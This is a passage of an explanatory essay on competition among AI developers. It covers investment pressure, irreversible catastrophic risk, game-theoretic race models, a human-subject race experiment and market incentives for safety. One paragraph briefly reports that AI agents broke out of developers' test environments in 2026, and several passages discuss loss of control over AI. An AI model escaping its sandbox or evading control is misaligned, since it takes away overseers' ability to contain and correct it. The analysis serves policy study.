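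Van Nieuwerburgh projected that Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Alphabet would together spend more than $800 billion on capital projects in 2026, more than their operations bring in. Wachter and Wachter conclude in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* that the five largest American technology firms "risk bankruptcy" unless their expected profits grow to match their investment.

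In principle, money already spent shouldn't affect whether a company releases a risky model, because the company can't recover it by waiting or hurrying. But some costs continue during a delay. Lenders charge interest, chips lose value, and many developers have compute commitments, which are contracts to pay for computing capacity over several years, often whether or not they use it. Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity it has ordered is available, according to Hindustan Times. If a safety problem delayed a new model by a month, Anthropic would still owe that month's payment, although it could use the capacity to serve customers with older models.

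The telecommunications boom shows that financial pressure doesn't always lead to unsafe products. In 2002 only 2.7% of the fibre-optic lines were in use. WorldCom, one of the largest telecommunications companies, had hidden its losses through accounting fraud and went bankrupt that year. Investors and employees bore much of the damage, and the spare cable was still usable. AI developers face similar financial pressure, but many of their decisions about how fast to move also affect safety.

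High costs also limit the number of competitors in AI, though no developer dominates the market yet. By the late 1990s Microsoft's Windows ran on more than 90% of personal computers, and today nearly all smartphones use either Apple's or Google's operating system. At least five American companies develop leading AI models, and about half a dozen Chinese companies have models that are behind by varying amounts.

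This leaves AI developers less commercially secure than Microsoft was when Gates put software security ahead of new features. Two customers provided nearly a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in 2025, and neither had a long-term contract, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI’s ‘existential risk’ to humans in its IPO filing*. Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk* reported that Anthropic also told investors that new models drive customers' use, and therefore its revenue. A company in that position has a strong reason to keep releasing models.

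### Harm that no patch can undo

Computers and the internet have made very expensive accidents and attacks possible. NotPetya, malicious software that spread worldwide in 2017, caused about $10 billion in damage by an American government estimate, but companies rebuilt their systems and carried on.

Some AI developers fear that AI could destroy humanity. Anthropic warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" in its draft prospectus. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's research on making AI systems do what their makers intend, put the chance that AI would kill humanity within a decade at more than 10%, according to Hindustan Times. His estimate is a personal judgement, since there are no past cases from which to calculate a rate. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, has suggested that the industry's calls for caution are meant to win over investors.

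A much lower probability would still matter, because fixing a technology after it fails works only if people can recover from the first failure. Samsung could replace its phones, and Microsoft's customers could install a patch. If someone used an AI model to help create a contagious disease, correcting the model would not stop the epidemic. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Existential Risks* (2002) that people cannot use trial and error against a disaster that ends humanity, because nobody would be left to learn from it.

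How a developer releases a model also affects whether the developer can correct problems later. A company that runs a model on its own servers can change or withdraw it within hours, much faster than Microsoft could get patches onto its customers' machines. If the company publishes the model's weights, the numbers that determine the model's behaviour, anyone can keep a copy and try to remove the safeguards, and the company can't take those copies back.

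Very large harms also weaken a company's financial incentive to be careful, because shareholders can't lose more than their shares are worth. The legal economist Steven Shavell analysed this problem in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). If a developer worth $1.5 trillion runs a 1-in-1,000 risk of causing $100 trillion in damage, the expected harm is $100 billion, but the expected loss to shareholders is at most $1.5 billion. Shareholders would lose money if the company paid $10 billion to remove the risk, even though society would gain $90 billion. The gap is much smaller for a phone that catches fire, because the manufacturer can afford to pay for most of the harm.

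The people who run an AI company would also suffer in a global catastrophe, so they have a personal reason to be careful, apart from the company's finances. But that reason is weaker for anyone who thinks a rival would create the same danger anyway.

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience because the dangers of AI are uncertain. They want society to limit the damage from failures and prepare to recover quickly, rather than restrict AI to a few trusted companies. This makes sense for cyberattacks and many other harms, but it can't help after a disaster that leaves no survivors. The disagreement over whether to restrict AI therefore depends largely on how likely such a disaster is and whether smaller failures would give warning of it.

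### When AI speeds up AI research

People also used earlier technologies to improve those same technologies. Engineers have long used computers to design the next generation of chips, and programmers use the internet to share code, but people still did most of the research. AI developers hope to automate much of the research, so that each model helps build a better successor.

In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi reads Anthropic's prospectus as a plan to "close the loop" in this way, and thinks the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to do so. Someone who believes this will think that a company loses more by pausing for safety than it would in an ordinary industry.

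Suppose two developers each make 10 units of progress a quarter, and one pauses for the first quarter to test its safeguards. If the pace of research stays constant, the cautious developer remains 10 units behind. If instead each developer's models double its research speed after every quarter of work, it makes 10 units of progress, then 20, 40 and 80. After a year, the developer that never paused has made 150 units of progress and the cautious one 70. The gap has grown from 10 units to 80, although the cautious developer is still only three months behind.

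If customers buy whichever model is best at the moment, a developer that pauses to test its model loses more sales as the gap in capability grows. Such rapid improvement also makes testing more valuable, because a new version could gain a dangerous ability before evaluators have finished testing the previous one.

Progress may not accelerate this rapidly, because experiments take time and computing power even when an AI system designs them, and new ideas may become harder to find. The cautious developer could catch up by copying published methods or hiring a rival's staff. The example shows how the incentive would work, but the actual rate of acceleration is uncertain.

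Slow adoption elsewhere in the economy gives little protection here, because a developer can use its own models without waiting for hospitals or banks to change. In survey data from Equitable Growth, computer and information research scientists had the highest rate of AI use of any occupation, at 87.3%. This doesn't prove that research has sped up, but it shows that people close to AI research have adopted the technology much faster than most other workers.

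The incidents of 2026 raise a similar problem for Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own, broke out of developers' test environments, so slow adoption by customers could not have prevented the breaches. Supporters of the "normal technology" view can reply that the known damage was limited and that developers responded with familiar measures, such as pausing training. Those who expect AI research to accelerate see the incidents as a warning that developers may have less time to respond to the next failure, at a time when each month of delay sets them back more.

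## Why would competing AI developers spend less on safety than they themselves want?

Suppose two developers are racing to build the same powerful AI system, and each chooses whether to be careful or fast. Whoever finishes first wins a prize of 100, which could stand for billions of dollars. If both choose the same speed, each has an even chance of winning. If only one goes fast, it wins 80% of the time. A fast winner has a 12% chance of causing a catastrophe, compared with 2% for a careful one. Each developer loses L in a catastrophe, whichever of them causes it.

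A developer's expected payoff is its chance of winning times 100, minus the chance of a catastrophe times L. Let L be 100, so that a catastrophe is as bad for each developer as winning is good. If both are careful, each expects 50 − 2 = 48. If both go fast, each expects 50 − 12 = 38. If only one goes fast, the chance of a catastrophe is 10% (80% of 12% plus 20% of 2%), so the fast developer expects 80 − 10 = 70 and the careful one expects 20 − 10 = 10.

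| A developer's expected payoff (L = 100) | Rival is careful | Rival is fast |
|---|---|---|
| Developer is careful | 48 | 10 |
| Developer is fast | 70 | 38 |

Each developer does better by going fast whether its rival is careful (70 rather than 48) or also goes fast (38 rather than 10). Both therefore go fast and expect 38, although both would prefer the 48 they could expect if both were careful. They know the risk exactly and dislike it, and each would give up as much as 10 for a rule that made both of them careful. The fishing crews face the same problem, except that they risk a shrinking stock rather than a catastrophe.

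A larger L can change the outcome. Against a careful rival, going fast adds 30 to the expected prize but raises the chance of a catastrophe from 2% to 10%. Care is the better choice if 8% of L is more than 30, so mutual care becomes stable once L exceeds 375. Against a fast rival, going fast also adds 30, but the chance of a catastrophe rises only from 10% to 12%, because the rival would probably have won and caused the danger anyway. Care is then the better choice only if 2% of L is more than 30, so mutual care is the only outcome once L exceeds 1,500.

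When L is between 375 and 1,500, it is stable for both developers to be careful and also for both to go fast, and the result depends on what each expects the other to do. If L is 1,000, each developer's expected payoff is 30 if both are careful and −70 if both go fast. But a developer that expects its rival to go fast will go fast too, because being careful would lower its expected payoff to −80.

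Game theorists call the situation at L = 100 a prisoner's dilemma. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay by a philosophy teacher, rejects that description of AI development. The two-developer game stops being a prisoner's dilemma once L passes 375. Below that point, a developer would break an agreement to be careful even if it were sure its rival would keep it, but above it, a developer would keep the agreement if it had good reason to trust its rival.

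### Skill, caution and enmity

Much of the later work on AI races builds on *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a short technical report from the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford University that the journal *AI & Society* published in 2016. In its model, each team can choose any level of precaution, instead of just careful or fast.

Each team in the model has a capability c, which is a random number between 0 and a maximum, μ. It chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. If μ is 10, dropping every precaution raises a team's score by at most 1, while capabilities can differ by as much as 10, so teams have little reason to do it. If μ is 0.5, a team that takes no precautions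 can beat a much more capable team that is more careful.

A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the other teams. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who succeeds, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and his co-authors looked for the Nash equilibrium, the point at which no team can gain by changing only its own choice. When no team knows any team's capability, including its own, n teams each choose a safety level of μ/(en), or 1 if that is lower. With μ = 2 and e = 1, two teams would be completely safe, but five teams would each choose 0.4, which makes the chance of a disaster 60%.

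All five teams would be better off if they agreed to be safe. Each has a one-in-five chance of winning at any safety level they share, so nobody's chance improves when they all cut precautions. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) shows that the average payoff in this model is proportional to the expected level of safety. For the five teams, it is 0.2 each under complete safety but only 0.08 at the level they choose.

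The surprising result concerns what teams know about one another. The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of a disaster when μ = 2:

| What each team knows | Two teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 19% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 23% | 67% |

A team that learns it is weak can hope to win only by taking risks. When every team's capability is public, the leader also knows how close the runner-up is, and it chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by the enmity between teams (e). If e is 1, a leader that is 0.3 ahead accepts a 70% chance of disaster, and a leader that is a full point ahead can be completely safe. Public information can be safer than private information when enmity is low and skill matters little, but the safest case is always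 the one in which teams know nothing about capabilities, including their own.

Public rankings of AI models place today's developers closer to the bottom row of the table than the top, at least for released models. The assumption about enmity is harder to accept, because few executives would consider a rival's commercial success as bad as a disaster. In the two-team example, halving the enmity nearly halves the danger.

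### Why more developers can make a race riskier

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models how the number of competitors affects a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that perform a wide range of mental tasks at least as well as people. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of "doom" but slows the firm down.

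When more firms divide the same total resources, each puts a larger share into speed. The two-developer game suggests two reasons. First, each firm has more to gain, because one of two equal developers already has a 50% chance of winning and can add at most 50 percentage points, while one of five starts at 20% and can add up to 80. Second, a developer among five is less likely to build the winning system, so its own precautions are less likely to matter.

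Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors also found that when the number of firms rises above a critical level, the expected value of reaching AGI turns from positive to negative for the firms, but they race anyway. In an interview with the University of Chicago's public policy school (UChicago Harris, 2026), Dziuda explained that a catastrophe would harm a firm whether or not it had taken part, so "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

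The same thing happens in the two-developer game when L is 1,000. Two fast developers each have an expected payoff of −70, so both would be better off if the race had never started. But if one dropped out and its rival still went fast, the one that dropped out would lose its chance of the prize and still face the 12% risk, for an expected payoff of −120. Dropping out would help only if the remaining developer then slowed down.

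*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from a different model, in which the shared catastrophe cancels out of each rival's decision about when to act. The two-developer game comes close to this when the rival is fast, because a developer's care then lowers the chance of a catastrophe only from 12% to 10%. If care did not change that chance, L would reduce the payoffs from care and speed equally, and no loss, however large, would make a developer slow down.

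UChicago Harris presents the model by Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors as an explanation of why some AI leaders warn about catastrophe while investing billions of dollars in the technology. The model shows that such behaviour can be consistent and sincere, but not that any particular leader is sincere, since an executive who merely wanted to impress investors could behave the same way.

### The contest for the prize and the shared hazard

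A developer in these models has two reasons to move too fast. It can take the prize from its rivals, and it doesn't bear all of the danger it creates. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tried to measure how much each contributes.

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, modelled three developers during a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer devotes a fixed 5% of its computing power to safety research and chooses how to divide the rest between making models more capable and serving customers. The safety research builds up knowledge that makes all later models less dangerous. Because the 5% is fixed, a developer can do more of this research before reaching a given level of capability only by advancing more slowly.

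The contest is for a commercial prize that a developer is more likely to win if it finishes early. In Gan's main scenario, a developer that finishes a year before two evenly matched rivals has a 55% chance of winning the prize, instead of one in three. The rivals together lose as much as the developer gains, because the prize is the same size whoever wins it.

A developer that moves faster adds to the risk of a catastrophe that would destroy every developer's stake in the industry, but it considers only the damage to its own. With three developers, each counts a third of the danger it adds. The hazard externality is the part it ignores.

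These two forces multiply each other. Gan measures danger as a cumulative hazard, H, where the probability of a catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H) and e is about 2.718. An H of 1.39 means a probability of 75%. When the three developers race, finishing a month earlier raises a developer's expected payoff by about 2.75%, with 0.25 percentage points coming from getting the money sooner and 2.5 from better odds of winning the prize. Because the developer counts only a third of the hazard, it will accept a month's delay only if the delay lowers H by at least 3 × 0.0275, or about 0.083.

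If all three developers delayed together, none would lose any chance of the prize, and they would take the whole hazard into account. They would then accept a month's delay if it reduced the hazard by just 0.0025. Each developer in the race therefore refuses delays that all three would accept together.

In the main scenario, racing developers put 50% of their computing power into capability research, finish in 18 months and face a 75% probability of catastrophe. If they chose one common level of research to maximise their joint payoff, they would put in 0.06%, take 69 months and face a 6% probability. To find out how much of this difference the contest explains, Gan removed one force at a time:

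- **Contest removed first:** the probability falls from 75% to 12%. This closes 63 of the 69 percentage points between racing and coordination, or 91% of the gap.
- **Hazard externality removed first:** the probability falls to 33%. Removing the contest afterwards closes the remaining 27 points, or 39% of the gap.

The average of the two orders is 65%. The order matters so much because neither force has much effect alone. Developers would put 0.33% of their computing power into capability research without the contest and 3.1% without the hazard externality, both far below 50%.

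These percentages depend on the assumed 75% probability and aren't measurements of the AI industry. Gan took that probability from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. When Gan started from 25% instead, the contest explained 69% of the gap if removed first, 20% if removed second and 44% on average, so the hazard externality explained more than half.

The speed of the race is also an assumption. Gan adjusted the strength of the contest until the three developers chose to put 50% of their computing power into research, so that strength includes whatever the other forces can't explain. If the probability of catastrophe at full speed is below about 11.8%, no strength of contest produces a race at that speed. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher gave 5% to 10%, but points out that the probability during a full-speed takeoff should be higher than a general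 estimate.

In Gan's model, too, risk rises with the number of developers. Two developers put 11% of their computing power into capability research and face a 53% probability of catastrophe, while four put in 95% and face 81%. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors divided a fixed pool of resources among the firms, whereas Gan gave each new developer its own computing power, so the result doesn't depend on the pool being fixed. It does partly depend on how each developer contributes to the danger. If every new developer adds its own fixed source of hazard, individual developers may slow down as more join, although the total risk still rose in every case Gan calculated.

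### An experiment with human players

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave, whereas a model shows what perfectly calculating players would do. For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, they recruited 338 participants online, paired them and asked each to run a company developing a technology.

In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time. Safe moved a player forward one step and Unsafe one and a half. Unsafe also earned the player more immediately, 2 or 2.4 units depending on the rival's choice, compared with 0.6 or 1 for Safe. The game lasted at least five rounds, and each round from the fifth on had a 20% chance of being the last, so an average game had nine. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 units, and the players split the prize if they were level.

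A player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the game. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. With a maximum of 60%, a player who chose Unsafe in half of the rounds had a 30% chance of a setback.

Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main hypotheses in advance, and the data supported neither. They expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but found no significant difference. (They added the 10% group later.) They also expected people's general willingness to take risks, measured before the game, to predict Unsafe choices, but it didn't.

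The rules may help explain why the maximum risk mattered so little. In a nine-round game against someone who always chose Safe, a single Unsafe choice was enough to win the whole prize, and even in the 90% group it carried only a 10% chance of a setback. But if both players kept choosing Unsafe, neither gained a lead and both built up risk. Over nine rounds, two players who always chose Safe would earn 59 units each. Two who always chose Unsafe would average slightly more in the 10% group, about 61, but only about 27 in the 60% group and 7 in the 90% group. Participants often chose Unsafe in all three groups.

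After the registered hypotheses failed, the researchers looked for other patterns. The clearest was that people tended to choose Unsafe after their rival did. For a participant who was level in the race and had just chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe. People who chose Unsafe in the first round also tended to choose it later.

The evidence on the effect of falling behind, from which the paper takes its title, is weaker. When both players had chosen Safe in the previous round, participants who were behind were more likely to switch to Unsafe than those who were ahead. The difference was barely statistically significant after controlling for first-round choices (p = 0.048) and not significant without that control (p = 0.113). For participants who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, the estimates point slightly the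 other way.

Fernández Domingos and Han then built a simplified model in which players imitate successful strategies. The most successful strategy was to start with Unsafe when the maximum risk was 60%, or Safe when it was 90%, and then copy the rival's last move. The model reproduces the broad pattern in the data, but the researchers chose its strategies after seeing how participants had behaved, so the match isn't an independent test of the model.

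The experiment supports the idea that one competitor's haste encourages another's, but it can't show that competition made people less careful, because it had no comparison group without rivals. The link between one player's move and the next may also partly reflect what happened earlier in the game. And the participants weren't running real AI companies, where they would have colleagues, regulators and reputations to consider.

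### How much is first place worth?

All of these results depend on a large reward for finishing first. The outcome of the two-developer game depends on the size of L relative to the prize. If the prize is 25 instead of 100, mutual care becomes stable once L exceeds about 94, so developers that stand to lose 100 can both be careful. In Gan's model, if the prize makes up 25% of the industry's final value instead of 50%, and nothing else changes, racing developers cut capability research from 50% of their computing power to about 8%, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 49%.

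Supporters of racing often expect the winner to gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead that would let it dominate the losers. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that this outcome is far from certain and that racing is riskier than its supporters believe. On that view, racing isn't in anyone's interest, and a developer that races is mistaken about what it stands to gain or lose.

No developer dominates the AI market so far. Customers can easily switch between models, which makes first place less valuable because a rival can win them back with its next release. Developers may therefore be competing for a long series of small gains, though a company that depends on the next one may still hurry.

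Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues need only assume that firms believe the reward for reaching AGI first is enormous, so firms could still race even if the reward turned out to be disappointing.

### Does safety always slow a developer down?

The models also assume that safety slows development. Armstrong and his co-authors subtract a team's safety from its score. In *To regulate or not* (2019), an earlier race model that Han helped to develop, safe developers pay an extra cost and move more slowly than unsafe ones. *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) notes that in models of this kind, companies typically compete by sacrificing safety, under a wide range of assumptions. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the models share the trade-off that makes the sacrifice worthwhile.

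The trade-off is real for testing before release and for safety research that uses scarce chips, but it is weaker for work that makes a model more reliable as well as safer. Where customers pay for safety, competition can increase it.

Slower development isn't always safer. In Gan's model, delay reduces risk by giving safety researchers time to learn, but it also prolongs exposure to AI systems that are already dangerous. If safety research taught nothing, delay would only add exposure, and neither racing nor cooperating developers would choose to slow down. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) cites a similar finding by Trammell and Aschenbrenner, who showed that faster technological progress can lower total risk when staying at the current level of technology is itself unsafe.

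Gan's model also can't explain why a developer's safety team might be too small, because it fixes safety research at 5% of computing power. Developers in the model earn no income from serving customers during the takeoff period, and Gan acknowledges that a developer free to choose would therefore move its customers' computing power into safety research. So the result is only about speed, which is one part of safety spending.

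Real developers may also misjudge the danger, which the two in the game know exactly. Suppose those two believed that a fast winner had a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, when the true figure was 12%. They would think mutual care worthwhile only if L exceeded 1,250, when the true threshold was 375. Tests for dangerous capabilities could correct the mistake, but testing also takes money and time. Bova and colleagues warn that competition can prevent developers from building up enough testing, or from acting on the results. Developers would then underestimate how dangerous their models are and notice too late when one passes a safety threshold. The argument is theoretical, and Bova and colleagues don't estimate how often this happens.

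### Who suffers if something goes wrong?

The two-developer game assumes that a catastrophe hurts both developers equally. If only the developer that causes it loses L, mutual care becomes stable when L reaches about 349, close to the original 375, but mutual haste stops being stable at about 536 instead of 1,500. The second threshold falls much further because a careful developer no longer bears the loss from a catastrophe its rival causes, so it has much more to gain from staying careful when the rival goes fast.

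The experiment resembles this version because a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk. *To regulate or not* makes the same assumption. People might behave differently if a rival's Unsafe choices could also wipe out their own earnings. The models suggest this would make a race harder to stop, but Fernández Domingos and Han didn't test it.

Real failures by AI developers fall between the two versions. If a company's chatbot gives dangerous advice, that company faces most of the lawsuits and bad publicity, and its rivals may even gain customers. An engineered epidemic or a loss of control over AI would hurt every developer, so the models of shared catastrophe are most accurate for the worst outcomes.

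Firms that would share the harm from unsafe AI don't always race. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time. In this model, equally advanced firms may both pause if they are only slightly past the point at which AI becomes unsafe.

Fear of a catastrophe can even be a reason to hurry if each developer thinks it is safer than its rival. Suppose a developer believes that its own system would carry a 6% risk if it went fast, while its rival's would carry 18%. If the rival goes fast and the developer stays careful, the developer's system carries only a 2% risk but has a 20% chance of winning, so the overall risk is 14.8%. If the developer also goes fast, the two have equal chances and the overall risk falls to 12%. In this case, a larger L strengthens the case for speed. If both developers think this way, both go fast to reduce the risk, although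 at least one of them is wrong about who is safer.

Many experts consider such races a serious danger. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 specialists in late 2025 to rate 24 kinds of AI risk over three rounds, showing them one another's reasoning. The panel placed competitive dynamics among the five most severe. It estimated a 16.6% chance that competition would cause catastrophic harm within five years, such as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, if developers and governments continued as they were. With practical countermeasures, the estimate fell below 10%. Saeri and colleagues describe the figures as a summary of expert opinion, not as known frequencies.

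The panel considered AI developers and governments most responsible for dealing with the risks, but users and the public most exposed to them. L includes only a developer's own losses from a catastrophe, and the coordinated pace in Gan's model is based only on the developers' joint payoff. Developers that stopped racing could therefore still choose a pace that is wrong for the public.

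## When does competition reward safety instead?

In many markets, safety helps a company win business, but the race models treat it as a burden with no benefit to the developer. Carmakers advertise their crash-test results, and parents pay more for a child seat they trust. If AI customers behave the same way, a developer that neglects safety could lose the business it hoped to win by moving fast.

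### Why a careful developer might win customers

Companies that use AI often pay for its mistakes themselves. Suppose an insurer uses a model to answer a million customer queries a month, and each serious error costs the insurer $500 in refunds and staff time. If one model makes 300 such errors a month and another makes 100, the second saves the insurer $100,000 a month, so the insurer should be willing to pay up to that much more for it. These companies can switch models easily, so a developer that makes its model more reliable can quickly take business from its rivals.

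Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says his company has benefited from this. "Businesses value trust and reliability," he told Fortune, describing "synergies" between safety work and making models that appeal to companies. Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025) reported his argument that businesses want models they can easily control and understand, and that the world needs such models to avoid disaster. Amodei has an interest in saying so, and Anthropic's customers may have chosen it mainly because its models write code well. Fortune (2026) agreed that the company's emphasis on safety had reassured corporate buyers, but suggested that his constant talk of danger might be part of the problem.

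Consumers may also reward a company for its principles. Anthropic's app rose to the top of Apple's download chart in the days after the company stood up to the Pentagon, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026). Publicity alone could have caused some of those downloads.

A disaster can cost a company far more than the precautions would have. Samsung lost more than $5 billion over a faulty phone. If an accident took 10% off Anthropic's valuation of about $1.5 trillion, its shareholders would lose $150 billion.

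### The race to the top

Anthropic claims that a careful company can also give its rivals a reason to strengthen their safeguards. It calls this a "race to the top", in which one developer adopts a safety practice, customers and governments come to expect it, and the others have to follow.

Anthropic's main example is its Responsible Scaling Policy, the safety framework it published in September 2023. Anthropic (2026) says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months, and that some companies also introduced filters like its own against biological weapons. It adds that these voluntary policies helped to shape the European Union's code of practice for AI developers and laws in California and New York.

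In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, Amodei said that the other companies had "all followed suit" within months, but Meta took 17 months to publish a framework, according to *Don't rely on a race to the top*, an essay on the forum LessWrong. The essay accepts that competition can push developers to fix faults that annoy their customers, but argues that it can't ensure that every developer adopts safe enough practices. A single careless developer could cause a catastrophe even if all the others had improved.

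The timing also doesn't prove that Anthropic caused the changes. Governments were pressing developers for safety policies in late 2023, so some companies might have published them anyway. And a rival can copy a policy without spending as much to carry it out.

An influential company can lower standards as well as raise them. When Anthropic revised its policy in February 2026, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, welcomed the greater openness but warned that other developers might use the revision as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Max Tegmark, founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, told Axios that all the developers "succumb to the incentives". He blamed the companies for not trying to turn their voluntary commitments into law, which might have prevented the race from escalating.

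### What customers need to know

Economists have long accepted that markets can make products safer. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* sets out what this requires. A company must know how dangerous its product is. Its customers must be able to find out, either before they buy or from the harm the product causes, and must care enough to pay more for safety or buy from someone else. The harm must fall on the company or its customers rather than on outsiders. The company must expect to deal with the same customers and regulators for long enough that its reputation matters.

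Customers don't always want more safety. When Ford sold seat belts as a $27 option in the 1950s, reportedly only 2% of buyers took them. Drivers wanted to pay less, so competition rewarded carmakers for selling cheaper cars.

Askell and colleagues think that most of these conditions are weaker for AI than for ordinary products. Customers can't check a neural network for hidden faults, and even developers struggle to predict when their models will fail. Waiting to see which products cause harm is a poor way for customers to learn about failures that nobody can reverse. A company that suddenly made several years' progress might also profit so much from its lead that it no longer needed customers' goodwill.

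Drug companies also gain a lot by reaching the market first, yet they don't usually skip safety tests. Askell and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that regulation, lawsuits and customers together make it expensive to sell unsafe drugs. The drug industry is evidence that competition and safety can coexist, but it doesn't show that competition alone produces safety.

Askell and colleagues also expect a developer to be more willing to cooperate on safety if it trusts its rivals to do the same, gains more from cooperation, loses less when a rival cuts corners, gains less by cutting corners itself, or worries more about what happens if nobody is careful. Payments from customers can change several of these factors at once.

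In the game with two developers, competition can reward safety if customers pay more for it. Suppose each developer would lose 500 in a catastrophe. Each then expects 40 if both are careful and −10 if both go fast. If only one goes fast, it expects 30 and the careful one expects −30. A developer does better by being careful only if it believes its rival is more than 67% likely to be careful too. If customers pay a careful developer an extra 10, whoever wins the race, that threshold falls to 33%. If they pay more than 20 extra, which is a fifth of the prize for winning, a developer does better by being careful whatever its rival does.

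### Why application companies and model providers differ

When a model makes a mistake, customers often blame the business that uses it rather than the company that trained it. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, the computer scientist Nikita Tsoy considers one model provider that serves several competing businesses, such as travel agencies with customer-service chatbots. If a chatbot gives a traveller bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency loses its reputation or pays a penalty, while the provider loses nothing directly.

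In Tsoy's model, the provider first decides how much safety training to give its AI model. Each agency then negotiates its own fee, adds safety training for its own chatbot and competes for travellers. More training reduces accidents, but each extra batch of data helps less than the one before.

Competition gives the agencies another reason to invest in safety. Suppose an agency spends $10 million on safety, which saves it $6 million in accidents. Its lower accident costs also let it expand and take $7 million of profit from its rivals. The agency gains $3 million overall, but the agencies as a group lose $4 million. Every agency has the same incentive, so together they spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profit.

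The excess can be large. Suppose five agencies sell moderately similar services (0.5 on the model's scale from 0 to 1), doubling the safety data halves the cost of accidents, and the agencies are still adding to the provider's training. Tsoy's formulas then give a safety level about 53% above the most profitable one for the industry, but about 3% below the best one for profits and customers' gains combined. If the services were more alike, the safety level would exceed both.

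Adding competitors can reduce safety. If the number of agencies rises from two to five in this example, the level of safety falls by about 17%. Each agency sells less, so it has less to gain from reducing the cost of accidents on each sale.

The provider has a different problem. Its training helps every agency, but it collects only part of the benefit. Suppose more training would cost the provider $10 million and be worth $16 million to the agencies together. If the provider can bargain for half that value, it gains $8 million in fees and loses $2 million overall, so it won't do the training. The agencies would be better off if they jointly paid the full $10 million. But each agency negotiates separately after the provider has spent the money, so it has no reason to cover its share of the cost. Tsoy calls this a collective-action problem.

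The agencies can make up for the provider's low investment by doing more training themselves. While they do, the total level of safety stays the same, though reaching it may cost more. They do this because accidents hurt them, but they would have no such reason to stop strangers from using the provider's model to design a weapon. The theoretical model explains why businesses may pay for reliable chatbots, but it covers only everyday errors such as toxic replies and bad advice, not the catastrophic risks that worry developers most. It also assumes that safety training never makes a chatbot less useful.

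### The safety that nobody buys

Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who founded GovAI, responds to the argument that customers reward safety by saying that competition already encourages safety that helps a company win. He is concerned about the kinds of safety that don't make a product more competitive.

Much of this remaining safety protects people other than the customer. A bank will pay for a chatbot that doesn't invent account balances, but it gains almost nothing from a filter that stops other people from asking about dangerous viruses. A medical company may even dislike the filter if it blocks legitimate questions. Amodei gave a similar example at the Council on Foreign Relations, where he said Anthropic had paid a team to study the inner workings of AI models for about four years, although the work had no commercial value in that time.

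Dafoe thinks competitors can take excessive risks with their own money or safety, as well as harm outsiders. Suppose two companies compete for a $100 million prize that goes to whichever spends more, and neither gets its spending back. In equilibrium each spends $50 million on average, so together they use up the value of the prize without harming anyone else. Dafoe measures competitive pressure by how much a little more effort improves a company's chance of winning. By this measure, pressure is greatest when rivals are close and disappears when one is so far ahead that extra effort makes no difference.

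His argument is partly true by definition, because he uses "safety" to mean only what competition doesn't reward. The practical question is how much safety competition leaves unrewarded, and some commercial work may reduce that amount. For example, a method that makes a model follow a customer's instructions more reliably might also make a dangerous loss of control less likely.

Having fewer competitors wouldn't necessarily make AI development safer. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, argue that a concentrated market may let developers take more account of safety risks, because they are under less pressure to release products quickly. But customers with few alternatives are less able to punish developers for poor products. Vipra and Korinek therefore suggest that governments may need to regulate the leading developers somewhat like public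 utilities, with minimum standards for safety and quality.

### When competition lowered standards

Scientists compete to publish first, much as developers compete to release first. Structural biologists work out the shapes of proteins and add them to the Protein Data Bank, a public database that gives each structure objective quality scores. A scientist who keeps working can improve the result, but risks losing the credit to a rival who publishes sooner. Hill and Stein predicted in *Race to the Bottom* that the most promising proteins would attract the most competitors and therefore the most rushed work.

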